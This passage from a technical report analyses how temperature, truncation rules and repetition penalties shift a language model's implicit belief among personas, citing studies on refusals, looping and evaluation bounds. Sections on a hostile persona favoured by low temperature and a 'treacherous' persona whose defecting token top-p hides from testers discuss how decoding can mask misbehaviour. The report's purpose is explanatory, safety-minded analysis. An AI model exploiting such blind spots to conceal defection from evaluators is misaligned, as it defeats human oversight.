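Greedy decoding has a strong effect in the opposite direction. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99% probability to Waluigi being the writer. It then gives A a probability of 50.5%, so the greedy decoder writes A. Each A doubles the odds on Luigi, and after twenty of them the probability that Luigi is writing is 99.99%. The decoder would have written the same letters from almost any starting probabilities, so the letters don't show which character was more probable at the start.

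### A hostile persona with the likeliest opening

In the two-letter example, the well-behaved character is also the more predictable one. Suppose instead that a reply could come from a polite persona with weight 0.8 or a hostile one with weight 0.2. The polite persona has ten possible single-token openings and uses each with probability 0.1. The hostile persona always opens with the same token, which is different from those ten.

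Under *p*, each polite opening has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the hostile opening has probability 0.2, so the hostile opening is the most probable token even though a polite reply is four times as likely as a hostile one. At *T* = 0.5, the decoder squares these probabilities. The hostile opening gets 0.04 and the ten polite ones get 0.0064 each, or 0.064 together, so the hostile opening's share is 0.04 / 0.104, or 38%.

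| Temperature | Chance of the hostile opening |
|---|---|
| 2 | 14% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 91% |
| Greedy choice | 100% |

Each opening identifies its persona with certainty, so these percentages are also the expected belief in the hostile persona after one token. Below a temperature of about 0.4, a hostile reply is more likely than a polite one.

The odds show where the reversal comes from. If the polite persona spreads its probability evenly over *k* openings, the odds of a hostile reply are

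(hostile weight / polite weight)^(1/*T*) × *k*^(1/*T* − 1)

At *T* = 0.5, the first factor is (1/4)² = 1/16, which favours the majority persona even more than the original odds of 1/4. The second factor is 10, because the polite persona's weight is split among ten tokens, and squaring each share separately gives a smaller total than squaring their sum. The product gives the minority persona odds of 0.625, or a probability of 38%.

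Every temperature below 1 makes the hostile persona more likely if its one opening is more probable than each polite opening. With ten equally probable polite openings, its weight only has to exceed 1/11, or about 9%. At a weight of 5%, the hostile opening would be less probable than each polite one, and a temperature of 0.5 would reduce its chance to 2.7%.

Low temperature favours personas that concentrate their probability on a few tokens, and these may be neither the majority nor the well-behaved ones. If the polite persona in the calculation had the single opening and the hostile one had ten, a low temperature would favour the polite persona by the same amount.

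### Predictability against typicality

Concentration alone isn't enough, as the case with a 5% weight shows. For a small reduction in temperature below 1, there is an exact condition. A persona gains if its tokens surprise the model less than average, where the surprise of a token is −ln *p*(*x*). A persona's average surprise has two parts:

average surprise of persona *i* = entropy of *p*ᵢ + KL(*p*ᵢ‖*p*)

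The entropy measures how unpredictable the persona is, and the KL divergence measures how far it is from the mixture. A persona can therefore gain by being predictable or by being close to the mixture.

The polite persona has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and its divergence from the mixture is 0.22, for a total of 2.53. The hostile persona has a larger divergence, 1.61, because its share of the mixture is small, but its entropy is 0, so its total is lower. The average total, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, is 2.34. The hostile persona's total is below this average, so its expected weight rises as soon as the temperature drops below 1, reaching 21.7% at *T* = 0.9.

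In a real model, a form letter, a slogan or a stock refusal would have low entropy at many of its tokens, while a thoughtful reply might open in many ways. This is a reason to expect stereotyped personas to become more likely at low temperatures, but whether they do in a given model also depends on the weight the model gives them and on how many of their tokens other personas share.

### Why cooling doesn't always have a steady effect

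Lowering the temperature does not always increase the drift. In the travel diary, the model gives "boot" a probability of 23%, "trunk" 37% and "car" 40%, and starts with a 40% belief that the author is British. At *T* = 0.5, "boot" becomes less likely relative to "trunk", and the expected belief in the British author falls to 36%. At *T* = 0.2, it falls to 30%. But at *T* = 0, greedy decoding always picks "car", which both authors use equally often, so the belief stays at 40%.

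Mattei and Loureiro found a related effect in the entropy of whole texts. For a single prediction, they prove that entropy, like many other measures of spread, never rises as the temperature falls. But a language model's complete texts don't always become less varied, contrary to a common assumption. Their counterexample uses texts of two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. If it is 1, the second is nearly a coin toss, again being 1 with probability 0.51. If the first token is 0, the second is also 0 with probability 0.99.

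The entropy of the complete text is the entropy of the first token plus the average entropy of the second. Working this out from their parameters gives:

| Temperature | Chance that the first token is 1 | Entropy of the two-token text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 1.074 nats |
| 0.57 | 51.8% | 1.052 nats |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 1.077 nats |
| 0.05 | 69.0% | 1.046 nats |
| Greedy choice | 100% | 0 |

Lowering the temperature makes each prediction sharper, but it also makes the first token more likely to be 1, which leads to the less predictable continuation. As the temperature falls from about 0.57 to 0.1, the second effect is stronger, so total entropy rises.

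This happens because the decoder adjusts each token's probability without accounting for what may follow it. Sharpening the probabilities of complete texts instead would lower the entropy steadily, but Mattei and Loureiro note that this is impractical for a language model because it requires a sum over every possible text.

If the first token is read as a choice between two authors, a rambling one (1) and a terse one (0), low temperature favours the rambling author. This qualifies the point about concentrated personas, because the effect depends on how a persona's probability is distributed over the next token, and a persona with one very likely opening may be highly unpredictable afterwards.

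The rise in the example is only 0.025 nats, about 2% of the total, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether the effect matters in real language models. The hostile persona example shows a larger reversal of a similar kind. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the opening token more predictable (its entropy falls from 2.34 to 2.08 nats) but makes the persona harder to predict (the split goes from 80/20 to 62/38).

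### Is low temperature the safe setting?

Developers often choose a low temperature when they want reliable behaviour, and it does make the decoder less likely to pick an absurd token that derails the rest of the text. It also suppresses Waluigi in the two-letter example. But it promotes the hostile persona in the example with ten polite openings, so we can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether a low temperature is safer.

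Providers give different advice on temperature. DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* recommends 0.0 for coding and mathematics, 1.3 for general conversation and 1.5 for creative writing. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Some hosted models no longer let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature settings, and Schmalbach, a software developer, reports the same of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The provider may still apply its own settings, so these models don't necessarily use exact sampling.

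A low temperature may improve accuracy only slightly. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gave three models 240 short problems in arithmetic and variable tracking. Two instruction-tuned models scored about the same with greedy decoding as at *T* = 1 (30.4% and 30.3% for one, 11.7% and 12.1% for the other). The third, a base model, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. One base model with such low scores is weak evidence about base models in general.

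Refusals are a closer test of the persona question, if a refusing assistant and a complying one count as two personas. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten replies from that model at *T* = 2, with a truncation rule to keep the text coherent. On average, 91.9% of the sampled replies were still refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts received at least one coherent reply that didn't refuse.

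The model Qwen2.5 refused 91 harmful requests in one test set under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". The well-behaved persona therefore has the likely opening in this case, and raising the temperature moves probability away from it. At *T* = 2, 43% of Qwen2.5's samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, although many of these were still refusals in other words.

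But this measure can only count against sampling, because it starts from prompts that the model refuses under greedy choice. It counts the refusals that sampling loses but not those it gains when the greedy reply complies. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that preserving greedy refusals gives no protection when the greedy reply complies. Their proposed decoder runs greedy choice for a few tokens and continues with it if the reply looks like a refusal. Otherwise it discards those tokens and samples at the high temperature. Using greedy choice only where it already favours the refusing persona raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3%.

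*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) avoids this one-sided selection. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four instruction-tuned models, running each request five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, without truncation. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed between runs for an average of 7.8% of prompts at *T* = 0 and 19.4% at *T* = 1. Larsen therefore recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical uses.

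Consistent text can still be unsafe. In the example with the hostile opening, greedy choice always produces hostile text. In Larsen's data, full compliance with harmful requests was lowest (3.0%) at *T* = 1, which amounts to exact sampling. Larsen cautions that this low rate may reflect less coherent replies rather than more robust refusals.

Even greedy choice did not make the models fully repeatable. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen attributes this mainly to tiny rounding differences in the hardware's calculations. When two tokens have almost equal scores, such a difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

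Consistency is still useful. A user who can resubmit a harmful request many times needs only one compliant reply, so random variation helps them. A developer also learns more from a single test at a low temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, one greedy run matched the majority label of five runs for 98.7% of prompts, compared with 90.3% at *T* = 1. If the greedy reply is hostile, a developer who tests the prompt will probably see it, but so will every user who sends the same prompt.

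## Top-k, top-p and min-p, which cut off unlikely tokens

Temperature changes the odds between tokens without making any of them impossible, whereas truncation rules set the probability of the least likely tokens to zero. This keeps out the absurd tokens that can derail a text.

### How each rule works

A decoder that truncates sorts the vocabulary by probability, keeps some of the tokens at the top and discards the rest. It then divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. If *S* is the kept set and *P*(*S*) is its total probability under the model,

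*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *P*(*S*) for tokens in *S*, and 0 for all others.

The rules differ only in where they put the cutoff:

- Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens.
- Top-p adds tokens from the top of the list until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced it under the name nucleus sampling.
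- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.05 and a top token at 60%, the cutoff is 3%.

Suppose there are only five possible tokens. A peaked prediction gives them 91%, 6%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and a flat one gives them 24%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 16%.

| Rule | Kept from the peaked prediction | Kept from the flat prediction |
|---|---|---|
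| Top-k, *k* = 3 | 3 tokens, 98% | 3 tokens, 66% |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 1 token, 91% | 5 tokens, 100% |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 2 tokens, 97% | 5 tokens, 100% |

Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p because no single *k* suits every prediction. A small *k* makes the text bland where many words would fit, and a large *k* allows unsuitable words where only a few would fit.

Each rule always keeps tokens above a certain probability. Top-p at 0.95 keeps any token with a probability above 5%, because the other tokens can't reach 95% without it. Min-p at 0.05 also keeps every such token, since its cutoff is at most 5%. Top-k at 40 keeps any token above 1/41, or about 2.4%, because there can't be 40 others at least as probable.

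### The drift from a kept set

Truncation gives a simple version of the drift formula. The reweighting ratio is 1/*P*(*S*) for every kept token and 0 for every other token. If *P*ᵢ(*S*) is the probability that persona *i* would write a token in *S*, the average ratio over that persona's tokens is *P*ᵢ(*S*)/*P*(*S*). Therefore

expected new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ *P*ᵢ(*S*) / *P*(*S*)

A persona gains if it puts more of its probability on the kept tokens than the mixture does.

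For example, a model might give equal weight to a plain writer and a colourful one as the author of a letter. The plain writer would choose one of the kept tokens 99% of the time and the colourful writer 91% of the time. The mixture puts 95% of its probability on the kept tokens, so sampling only from them raises the expected weight on the plain writer from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.99 / 0.95, or 0.521.

Bayes' rule would give the same result to someone who learned only that the writer had chosen a token from *S*. On average, truncation shifts the model's belief as if the writer had avoided unusual words, even though the decoder removed them.

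*Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) derives a distance between truncation rules that limits how far one cutoff can move a persona belief. Most rules keep tokens from the top of the same ranked list, so of any two kept sets, one contains the other. The distance between the two rules at that step is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller set's total probability to the larger's. For a rule that keeps the set *S*, the distance from exact sampling, which keeps every token, is 1 − *P*(*S*). Switching from one rule to the other at that step can change the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a persona belief, by at most the distance between them.

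Top-p at 0.95 can therefore move an expected belief by at most 5 percentage points per token. Top-k has no such fixed limit, because it can discard a large share of the probability when the prediction is flat (34% in the table). Min-p can do the same if enough tokens fall just below its cutoff.

Top-k can make a minority persona more likely. In the previous section's example, the hostile persona has a weight of 0.2 and a single opening, while the polite persona has ten openings, each with a probability of 0.08 under the mixture. With *k* = 5, the decoder keeps the hostile opening and four of the polite ones, so the chance of a hostile reply rises from 20% to 0.2 / 0.52, or 38%, the same as at a temperature of 0.5. Top-p at 0.95 keeps all eleven openings and leaves the chance at 20%.

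These calculations assume a temperature of 1. If the decoder changes the temperature before truncating, the ratio is no longer the same for every kept token, and the general drift formula applies.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) give an example in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. After the single word "Donald", GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p at 0.95 keeps only "Trump". Some writers in the mixture would be starting a text about a different Donald. Top-p removes all of their next words, so their expected weight falls to zero after one token. Together they had at most 4%, so the absolute change is small, but this decoder will never continue "Donald" with a text about their subject.

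### A persona that rarely reveals itself

The effect is larger when two personas differ only in a rare act. Suppose, for simplicity, that each step offers two tokens, an ordinary one and a defecting one. A loyal persona never chooses the defecting token, while a treacherous one chooses it with probability 0.02 at each step. Each persona starts with a weight of 0.5.

The model initially gives the defecting token a probability of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. With top-p at 0.95, the ordinary token reaches the threshold by itself with a probability of 0.99, so the decoder discards the defecting one. The ordinary token then counts as slight evidence of loyalty, since the loyal persona was certain to write it and the treacherous one had a 98% chance of doing so. This lowers the probability of defection at the next step, so the decoder discards the defecting token again.

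After 100 ordinary tokens, the odds on the loyal persona are 1 to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 1 to 0.133, which gives a belief of 0.88 in that persona. Every run reaches this value because only one token was available to the decoder at each step.

| Decoder | Result after 100 tokens | Share of runs | Belief in the loyal persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sampling | No defection | 57% | 0.88 |
| Exact sampling | At least one defection | 43% | 0 |
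| Top-p, 0.95 | No defection | 100% | 0.88 |

Under exact sampling, 43% of runs expose the treacherous persona. These balance the gradual rise in belief in the other runs, so the average belief stays at 0.5. Top-p removes the runs that would have exposed the persona, without changing what the model infers from any given text.

The result is the same if the ordinary token stands for thousands of tokens that both personas use in the same proportions, as long as the defecting token ranks below the cutoff. For top-k, this means at least *k* ordinary tokens must be more probable than the defecting one.

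### Is the higher belief a mistake?

Under exact sampling, 88% of the texts with no defection in 100 tokens come from the loyal persona, in the sense that picking one persona at the start would give the same texts at the same rates. The model's inference is therefore correct for exactly sampled text. But top-p would have produced a text without defections from either persona, so someone who knew the decoder's settings would learn nothing from their absence and would keep the belief at 0.5. The model treats the text as exactly sampled because nothing in it shows that the decoder had removed the option to defect.

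The belief is harder to call wrong as a prediction of the text that follows. If the decoder switches to exact sampling after 100 tokens, the chance that a defection ever occurs is 12%, exactly as the belief implies, because the model's own predictions, now conditioned on the 100 clean tokens, generate the rest of the text. If top-p remains in use, the model overestimates the chance of a defection, since it still gives the next token a 0.2% chance of being one and top-p always cuts that option off.

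However, the belief is misleading evidence of what the model would have done under another decoder. Exact sampling from the original prompt leads to a defection within 100 tokens in 43% of runs, so a tester who drew ten such texts would have a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one. Ten thousand texts drawn with top-p would contain none, and reweighting them afterwards can't correct for this because there are no defections to reweight.

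*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model's reply has some property, such as containing no toxic language. It explores possible replies one token at a time, beginning with the most probable. To save computation, it stops exploring tokens outside a top-p of 0.99 or a top-k of 500 at each step, but it counts their probability as unresolved rather than as zero. This makes the bounds wider, but they still hold for the model's full predictions.

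Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on prompts designed to provoke toxic replies of up to 32 tokens. They called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of giving a toxic reply. With the same computing budget, their program proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that counted only the replies it had sampled. They state that the guarantees apply only to exact sampling at a temperature of 1. Proof that a model can defect under exact sampling may therefore be weak evidence about a product that uses top-p, and finding no defection under top-p is weak evidence that the model won't defect under exact sampling.

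### The case for cutting the tail

The strongest reason to truncate is that the predictive distribution *p*, which this report has so far used as the baseline for decoders, may be wrong about unlikely tokens. If *p* gives these tokens a higher probability than they have in human writing, removing them could bring the text closer to human writing.

Holtzman and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 Large. They gave the model the openings of web pages, generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoder, and measured the continuations' perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives each token. A perplexity of 12 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 12 equally likely tokens.

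| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.38 |
| Exact sampling | 22.73 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 6.88 |
| Top-k, *k* = 640 | 13.82 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 13.13 |

If the model had predicted human writing perfectly, exact sampling would have matched the human figure. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (Trauger and Tewari, 2025) proves more generally that if a model's next-token predictions converge to the true probabilities, exact sampling produces whole texts with their true frequencies. The gap between 22.73 and 12.38 therefore indicates errors in the model's predictions. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gap to tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens that together get too much probability.

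Texts can have the same perplexity and still differ, because a decoder can get the average right while never writing certain things. Holtzman and colleagues encountered this with a score that combines human ratings with the probabilities of the texts. Top-k and top-p initially scored almost zero, although people liked their output, because both rules make most tokens impossible. After Holtzman and colleagues mixed 10% of the original distribution back in to obtain usable scores, top-p at 0.95 scored 0.97, against 0.67 for exact sampling, which needed no such adjustment.

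Hewitt and colleagues offer an explanation of where the excess probability comes from. Training penalises a model by −ln *p*(*x*) for each token *x* that occurs, and this penalty has no upper limit as *p*(*x*) approaches zero. A model that can't tell exactly which words are impossible does better to give every word a little probability. They represent the result as a mixture:

*p*(*x*) = *λ* *p*\*(*x*) + (1 − *λ*) *u*(*x*)

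Here *p*\* is the true distribution of human text, *u* is nearly uniform noise over the vocabulary, and *λ* is close to 1. Truncation is then an attempt to recover the tokens that have nonzero probability under *p*\*.

The kept-set formula shows how well truncation can remove noise. Suppose noise has a weight of 3% and spreads evenly over 50,000 tokens, and the decoder keeps 500 tokens that hold 98% of the true distribution. The kept set contains only 1% of the noise, so the share of tokens that come from noise falls from 3% to 0.03%. In a text 500 tokens long, the expected number of noise tokens falls from 15 to about 0.16. Truncation suppresses a persona with unusual vocabulary through the same mathematics, but suppressing noise is desirable.

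Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the damage from noise with a much simpler model, which predicts each word from how often it followed the previous four words in a corpus. They mixed in a uniform distribution to avoid zero probabilities. Once the decoder drew a word that had never followed the previous four, the resulting phrase was new to the model, so it had to choose the next word from the uniform distribution alone, and the text turned into nonsense.

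### Noise or a rare persona?

This defence doesn't justify removing the defecting token. Even if noise had a weight of 20%, spreading it evenly over 50,000 tokens would give each only 0.0004%. The defecting token starts at 1%, about 2,500 times as much. Under Hewitt and colleagues' assumptions, noise can't explain a probability that high, so some human writers must use the token.

They make the same criticism of top-p in general, because it can discard a token with a probability of several percent when another token is very likely. Their alternative, η-sampling (eta-sampling), removes a token only if its probability is below both a small fixed threshold, such as 0.0009, and a second threshold that falls as the entropy of the prediction rises. The second threshold prevents the removal of the many reasonable words that can follow an opening like "The".

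In the loyalty example, the choice of cutoff rule determines how long defection remains possible. Each ordinary token lowers the defecting token's probability, and once that probability falls below the cutoff, the model can no longer produce the token that would reveal the treacherous persona.

| Decoder | Ordinary tokens before defection becomes impossible | Chance that a defection ever occurs |
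|---|---|---|
| Exact sampling | No limit | 50% |
| η-sampling, 0.0009 | 152 | 48% |
| Top-p, 0.995 | 55 | 34% |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 0 | 0% |

In their model, a gentler rule can therefore remove nearly all the noise while barely changing the balance between personas. Real decoding is harder because the noise may not be uniform. Hewitt and colleagues also assume that a model's estimates are better when many words are plausible, an assumption they themselves call tenuous.

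Their tests on GPT-2 models support truncation more clearly than any particular truncation rule. With the largest model, sampling without truncation scored 0.882 on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, where higher is better. Top-p scored 0.944 and η-sampling 0.942. But people judging the endings of long documents preferred η-sampling to top-p by 53% to 40%, with the rest undecided or rejecting both. They also preferred the human endings to either method's.

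*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) gives the defence a mathematical basis. It proves that discarding every token below a probability threshold can guarantee that each sampled token has nonzero probability in the true distribution. It also proposes a more selective method based on a known source of error, the softmax bottleneck. A network computes its scores from an internal representation with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so it can't represent every possible distribution. The method uses the form of this error to show that some tokens have nonzero true probability, without relying on a threshold. In pilot tests, it beat its threshold-based counterpart when the settings were close to always choosing the most likely token.

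The guarantee concerns the tokens that a decoder keeps and doesn't imply that the discarded tokens were errors. A rule that kept only the top token could satisfy it while removing most of the personas. In discussing their work's limitations, Hewitt and colleagues ask which sources of language are lost to truncation without anyone noticing, and say this would be very difficult to work out. They also warn that truncation could stop models from discussing topics and names that are already rare.

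### The dispute over min-p

Min-p became popular because it adapts to the model's confidence and was expected to produce text that was both creative and coherent. Nguyen and colleagues argued for it in a 2025 paper, but Schaeffer and colleagues disputed the results the same year. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, Schaeffer's team used 6,000 hours of A100 processor time to compare the methods and found that min-p's reported advantage disappeared when every method's settings were tuned equally.

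Khanbayov and Kurban looked for a way to compare truncation rules using less compute. They run two decoders together so that both pick the same token whenever possible, and the outputs diverge only when the more permissive decoder draws a token that the stricter one discarded. With a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems, the outputs of min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95 had diverged in 73% of cases after 256 tokens and in 93.5% after 1,024.

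The separation made little difference to accuracy. Across eight pairs of settings on the same model and problems, accuracy never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points, even though the two rules usually produced different texts.

This suggests that a developer can choose between common truncation rules without much effect on short mathematics questions, but it doesn't show whether the choice affects the persona. Two writers may reach the same answer with different manners or intentions, and a grader that checks only the answer can't tell them apart. The separation rate limits how far apart the two rules can be on any measure between 0 and 1, including a persona belief, but at 1,024 tokens this limit is about 0.94, which rules out almost nothing. Khanbayov and Kurban also note that developers designed these rules for open-ended writing, which the study did not test.

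### Text that never ends

A truncation rule can also remove the special token that marks the end of a document and stops generation when the decoder draws it. Welleck and colleagues found in 2020 that truncation can give positive probability to infinitely long texts, a result that Hewitt and colleagues cite.

Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 2% at every step. Exact sampling will eventually end the text with probability 1, after 50 tokens on average. But if the more probable tokens always add up to at least 95%, top-p at 0.95 discards the end token every time. The text then never ends, even though the model assigns endless text a probability of zero.

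The same cutoff can also change which persona the model infers. Suppose a prompt fits two writers equally well, and their prose is identical except that the terse one stops with probability 2% after each token and the rambling one with probability 0.1%. If the decoder keeps discarding the end token, every further token is evidence for the rambling writer. After 200 tokens, the probability of the rambling writer is 0.98, and the model then predicts about another 1,000 tokens of text.

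In practice, systems limit the length of texts, and many texts reach a clear stopping point. Top-p at 0.95 can't discard the end token once its probability exceeds 5%. The risk is greatest for texts that could stop almost anywhere but never have to, such as a list, a diary or a long argument.

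## Penalties on repeated tokens

Low temperatures and tight cutoffs make a text more likely to get stuck repeating one phrase until it reaches its length limit. Developers use repetition penalties to prevent this. These penalties make the reweighting ratio depend on which tokens have already appeared, so a persona can lose weight because it consistently uses the same tokens.

### Why texts get stuck

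Holtzman and colleagues counted how many of their GPT-2 Large continuations ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times.

| Text | Share ending in repetition |
|---|---|
| Human writing | 0.28% |
| Exact sampling | 0.22% |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40, with temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Greedy choice | 73.66% |

Text sampled exactly from the model's distribution got stuck in repetition about as rarely as human writing does, so the decoder caused most of these loops. Holtzman and colleagues also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, even if its words are random.

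Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this feedback in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles and fed it single sentences repeated up to 100 times. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random words. When a sentence appeared a second time, over 90% of its words were more probable than the first time. Their probabilities kept rising with further repetitions and then levelled off.

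Sentences that were more probable at the start gained probability faster as they were repeated. Greedy decoding is therefore especially prone to repetition, because it writes probable sentences and still takes the top token when that token begins a repeat. In the greedy continuations, 44.2% of four-word sequences were duplicates, compared with 1.1% in human text and 1.4% with top-p at 0.9.

The persona view offers one explanation for why repetition reinforces itself. Suppose an ordinary writer repeats the previous sentence one time in 1,000, while a rare kind of writer, such as someone writing a chant, repeats it 99% of the time. If the chant writer starts with a weight of 1 in 10,000, one repetition raises that weight to 9% and a second raises it to 99%. The predicted chance that the next sentence will be a repeat rises from 0.1% to 9% to 98%.

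Researchers still disagree about why models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two possible causes, repetition in the training text and copying circuits in the trained network. The chanter persona fits the first explanation more directly, but a network could also use a copying circuit to infer that persona.

### How much current models loop

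In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report that leading chat models largely no longer need a penalty, even with greedy decoding. Open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, still need one. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. All the models looped at low temperatures, and OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a higher temperature reduces looping without removing its cause.

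Some models also loop at ordinary settings. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists at a temperature of 0.7. The worst case was a request for the 88 constellations, where one model looped in seven of eight attempts. In one answer it listed 47 constellations, mostly correctly, and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41.

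How often text degenerates depends heavily on the model and the task. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8% of all generations contained degenerate text, including 1.9% of those from DeepSeek's models and 10.3% of those from Qwen's. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) ran each model with its developer's recommended settings. When the prompts asked for structured output such as tables or logs, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its texts and Llama 3.1 8B in 16%. For ordinary prose, the rates were 0% and 7%.

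Chen and Wang also show how truncation can trap a text in a loop. Top-p at 0.9 discards every alternative once the next token of the loop reaches a probability of 90%. If this happens at every token of the repeated phrase, the text can't leave the loop. They tested eleven open models on sentences and other short passages repeated up to 200 times. By the last ten repetitions, top-p had discarded every alternative at every token for 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model.

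Under exact sampling, a model caught in a loop always has some chance of leaving it, but that chance can be tiny. Qwen3-4B still looped to the length limit in 24 of 360 structured texts under exact sampling, compared with 59 at its recommended settings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0 and 54.

### Four kinds of penalty

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) proposed near-greedy decoding with a penalty on tokens already generated, now often called the repetition penalty. The aim was to keep the accuracy of greedy decoding without its tendency to get stuck repeating text. For example, a good model asked for the capital of Australia ranks Canberra first but gives Sydney and Melbourne some probability, so sampling will sometimes produce a wrong answer.

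If *z* is a token's logit and *c* is the number of times the token has appeared, the common penalties work as follows:

- The CTRL penalty replaces *z* with *z*/*θ* if the token has appeared at all. Keskar and colleagues recommend a *θ* of about 1.2.
- A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount *β* if the token has appeared at all.
- A frequency penalty subtracts *αc*, so it grows with every use.
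- A ban on repeated n-grams gives zero probability to any token that would complete a sequence of *n* tokens already in the text. With *n* = 3, a text that has mentioned "New York City" can't follow "New York" with "City" again, if each word is one token.

Subtracting an amount *d* from a logit multiplies the token's probability by e^(−*d*), before the decoder rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A frequency penalty of 0.5 subtracts 2 from the logit of a token that has already appeared four times, which multiplies its probability by e^(−2), or about 0.14.

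Chen and Wang distinguish penalties that have a maximum from penalties that keep growing as a token repeats. Top-p at 0.9 removes every alternative to a repeated token once that token's probability reaches 90%, and a presence penalty of 1 only raises this threshold to 96.1%. In ten of their eleven models, 77% to 100% of the repeated passages were still inescapable with this penalty. A frequency penalty that counted tokens across the whole text made all of them escapable.

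But a penalty that keeps growing also falls on words that every writer needs. If "the" has occurred 50 times, a frequency penalty of 0.3 subtracts 15 from its logit, which cuts its probability relative to an unused word by a factor of about three million. Ginart and colleagues saw this effect in long mathematical answers from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, where one token repeated until its penalty became too high and another token took its place.

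### The arbitrary zero in the CTRL penalty

The CTRL penalty depends on the zero point of the logits, which is arbitrary because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

Suppose there are two possible tokens, with logits of 4 and 3, and only the first has appeared before. Its probability is 0.73. A penalty of 1.2 reduces its logit to 3.33 and its probability to 0.58. If the logits were 14 and 13 instead, the first token's original probability would still be 0.73, but the penalty would reduce its logit to 11.67 and its probability to 0.21.

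The original formula can also make a repeated token more likely if its logit is negative. With logits of −6 and −7, dividing the repeated token's −6 by *θ* gives −5 and raises its probability to 0.88. Software therefore usually multiplies negative logits by *θ* instead. This gives −7.2 and lowers the probability to 0.45, though the size of the reduction still depends on the logits' absolute values.

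Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, found that at *θ* = 1.3, shifting all of a model's logits by a constant changed 58% to 96% of the tokens that greedy decoding chose. Real models' logits have very different zero points, so the same penalty setting is mild in one model and severe in another.

Hollows notes that applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw logits removes this dependence. The penalty is then consistent across models, and in the example it lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.72 whatever the offset. However, the log-probability of a nearly certain token is close to zero, so multiplying it has almost no effect. A token at 99% stays at 99%, so this version would do little against an established loop.

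### A persona with a catchphrase

Suppose a chatbot could be playing either of two sailors, each with a weight of 0.5. The captain opens 80% of his replies with "Ahoy", and the mate 20%. Their other replies open with a greeting that hasn't appeared yet. The rest of each reply gives no evidence about which sailor is speaking.

The decoder applies a frequency penalty of 0.69, which halves the odds of "Ahoy" for each earlier use. The first reply has no penalty, so it opens with "Ahoy" half the time. If it does, the probability that the speaker is the captain rises to 0.8, and the model gives "Ahoy" a 68% probability of opening the second reply. The penalty lowers this to 52%.

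In general, a penalty multiplies a persona's expected weight by the average of e^(−*d*) over that persona's tokens, divided by the average over the mixture's tokens. After one "Ahoy", the captain's average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and the mixture's is 0.66. The captain's expected weight therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.66 ≈ 0.73.

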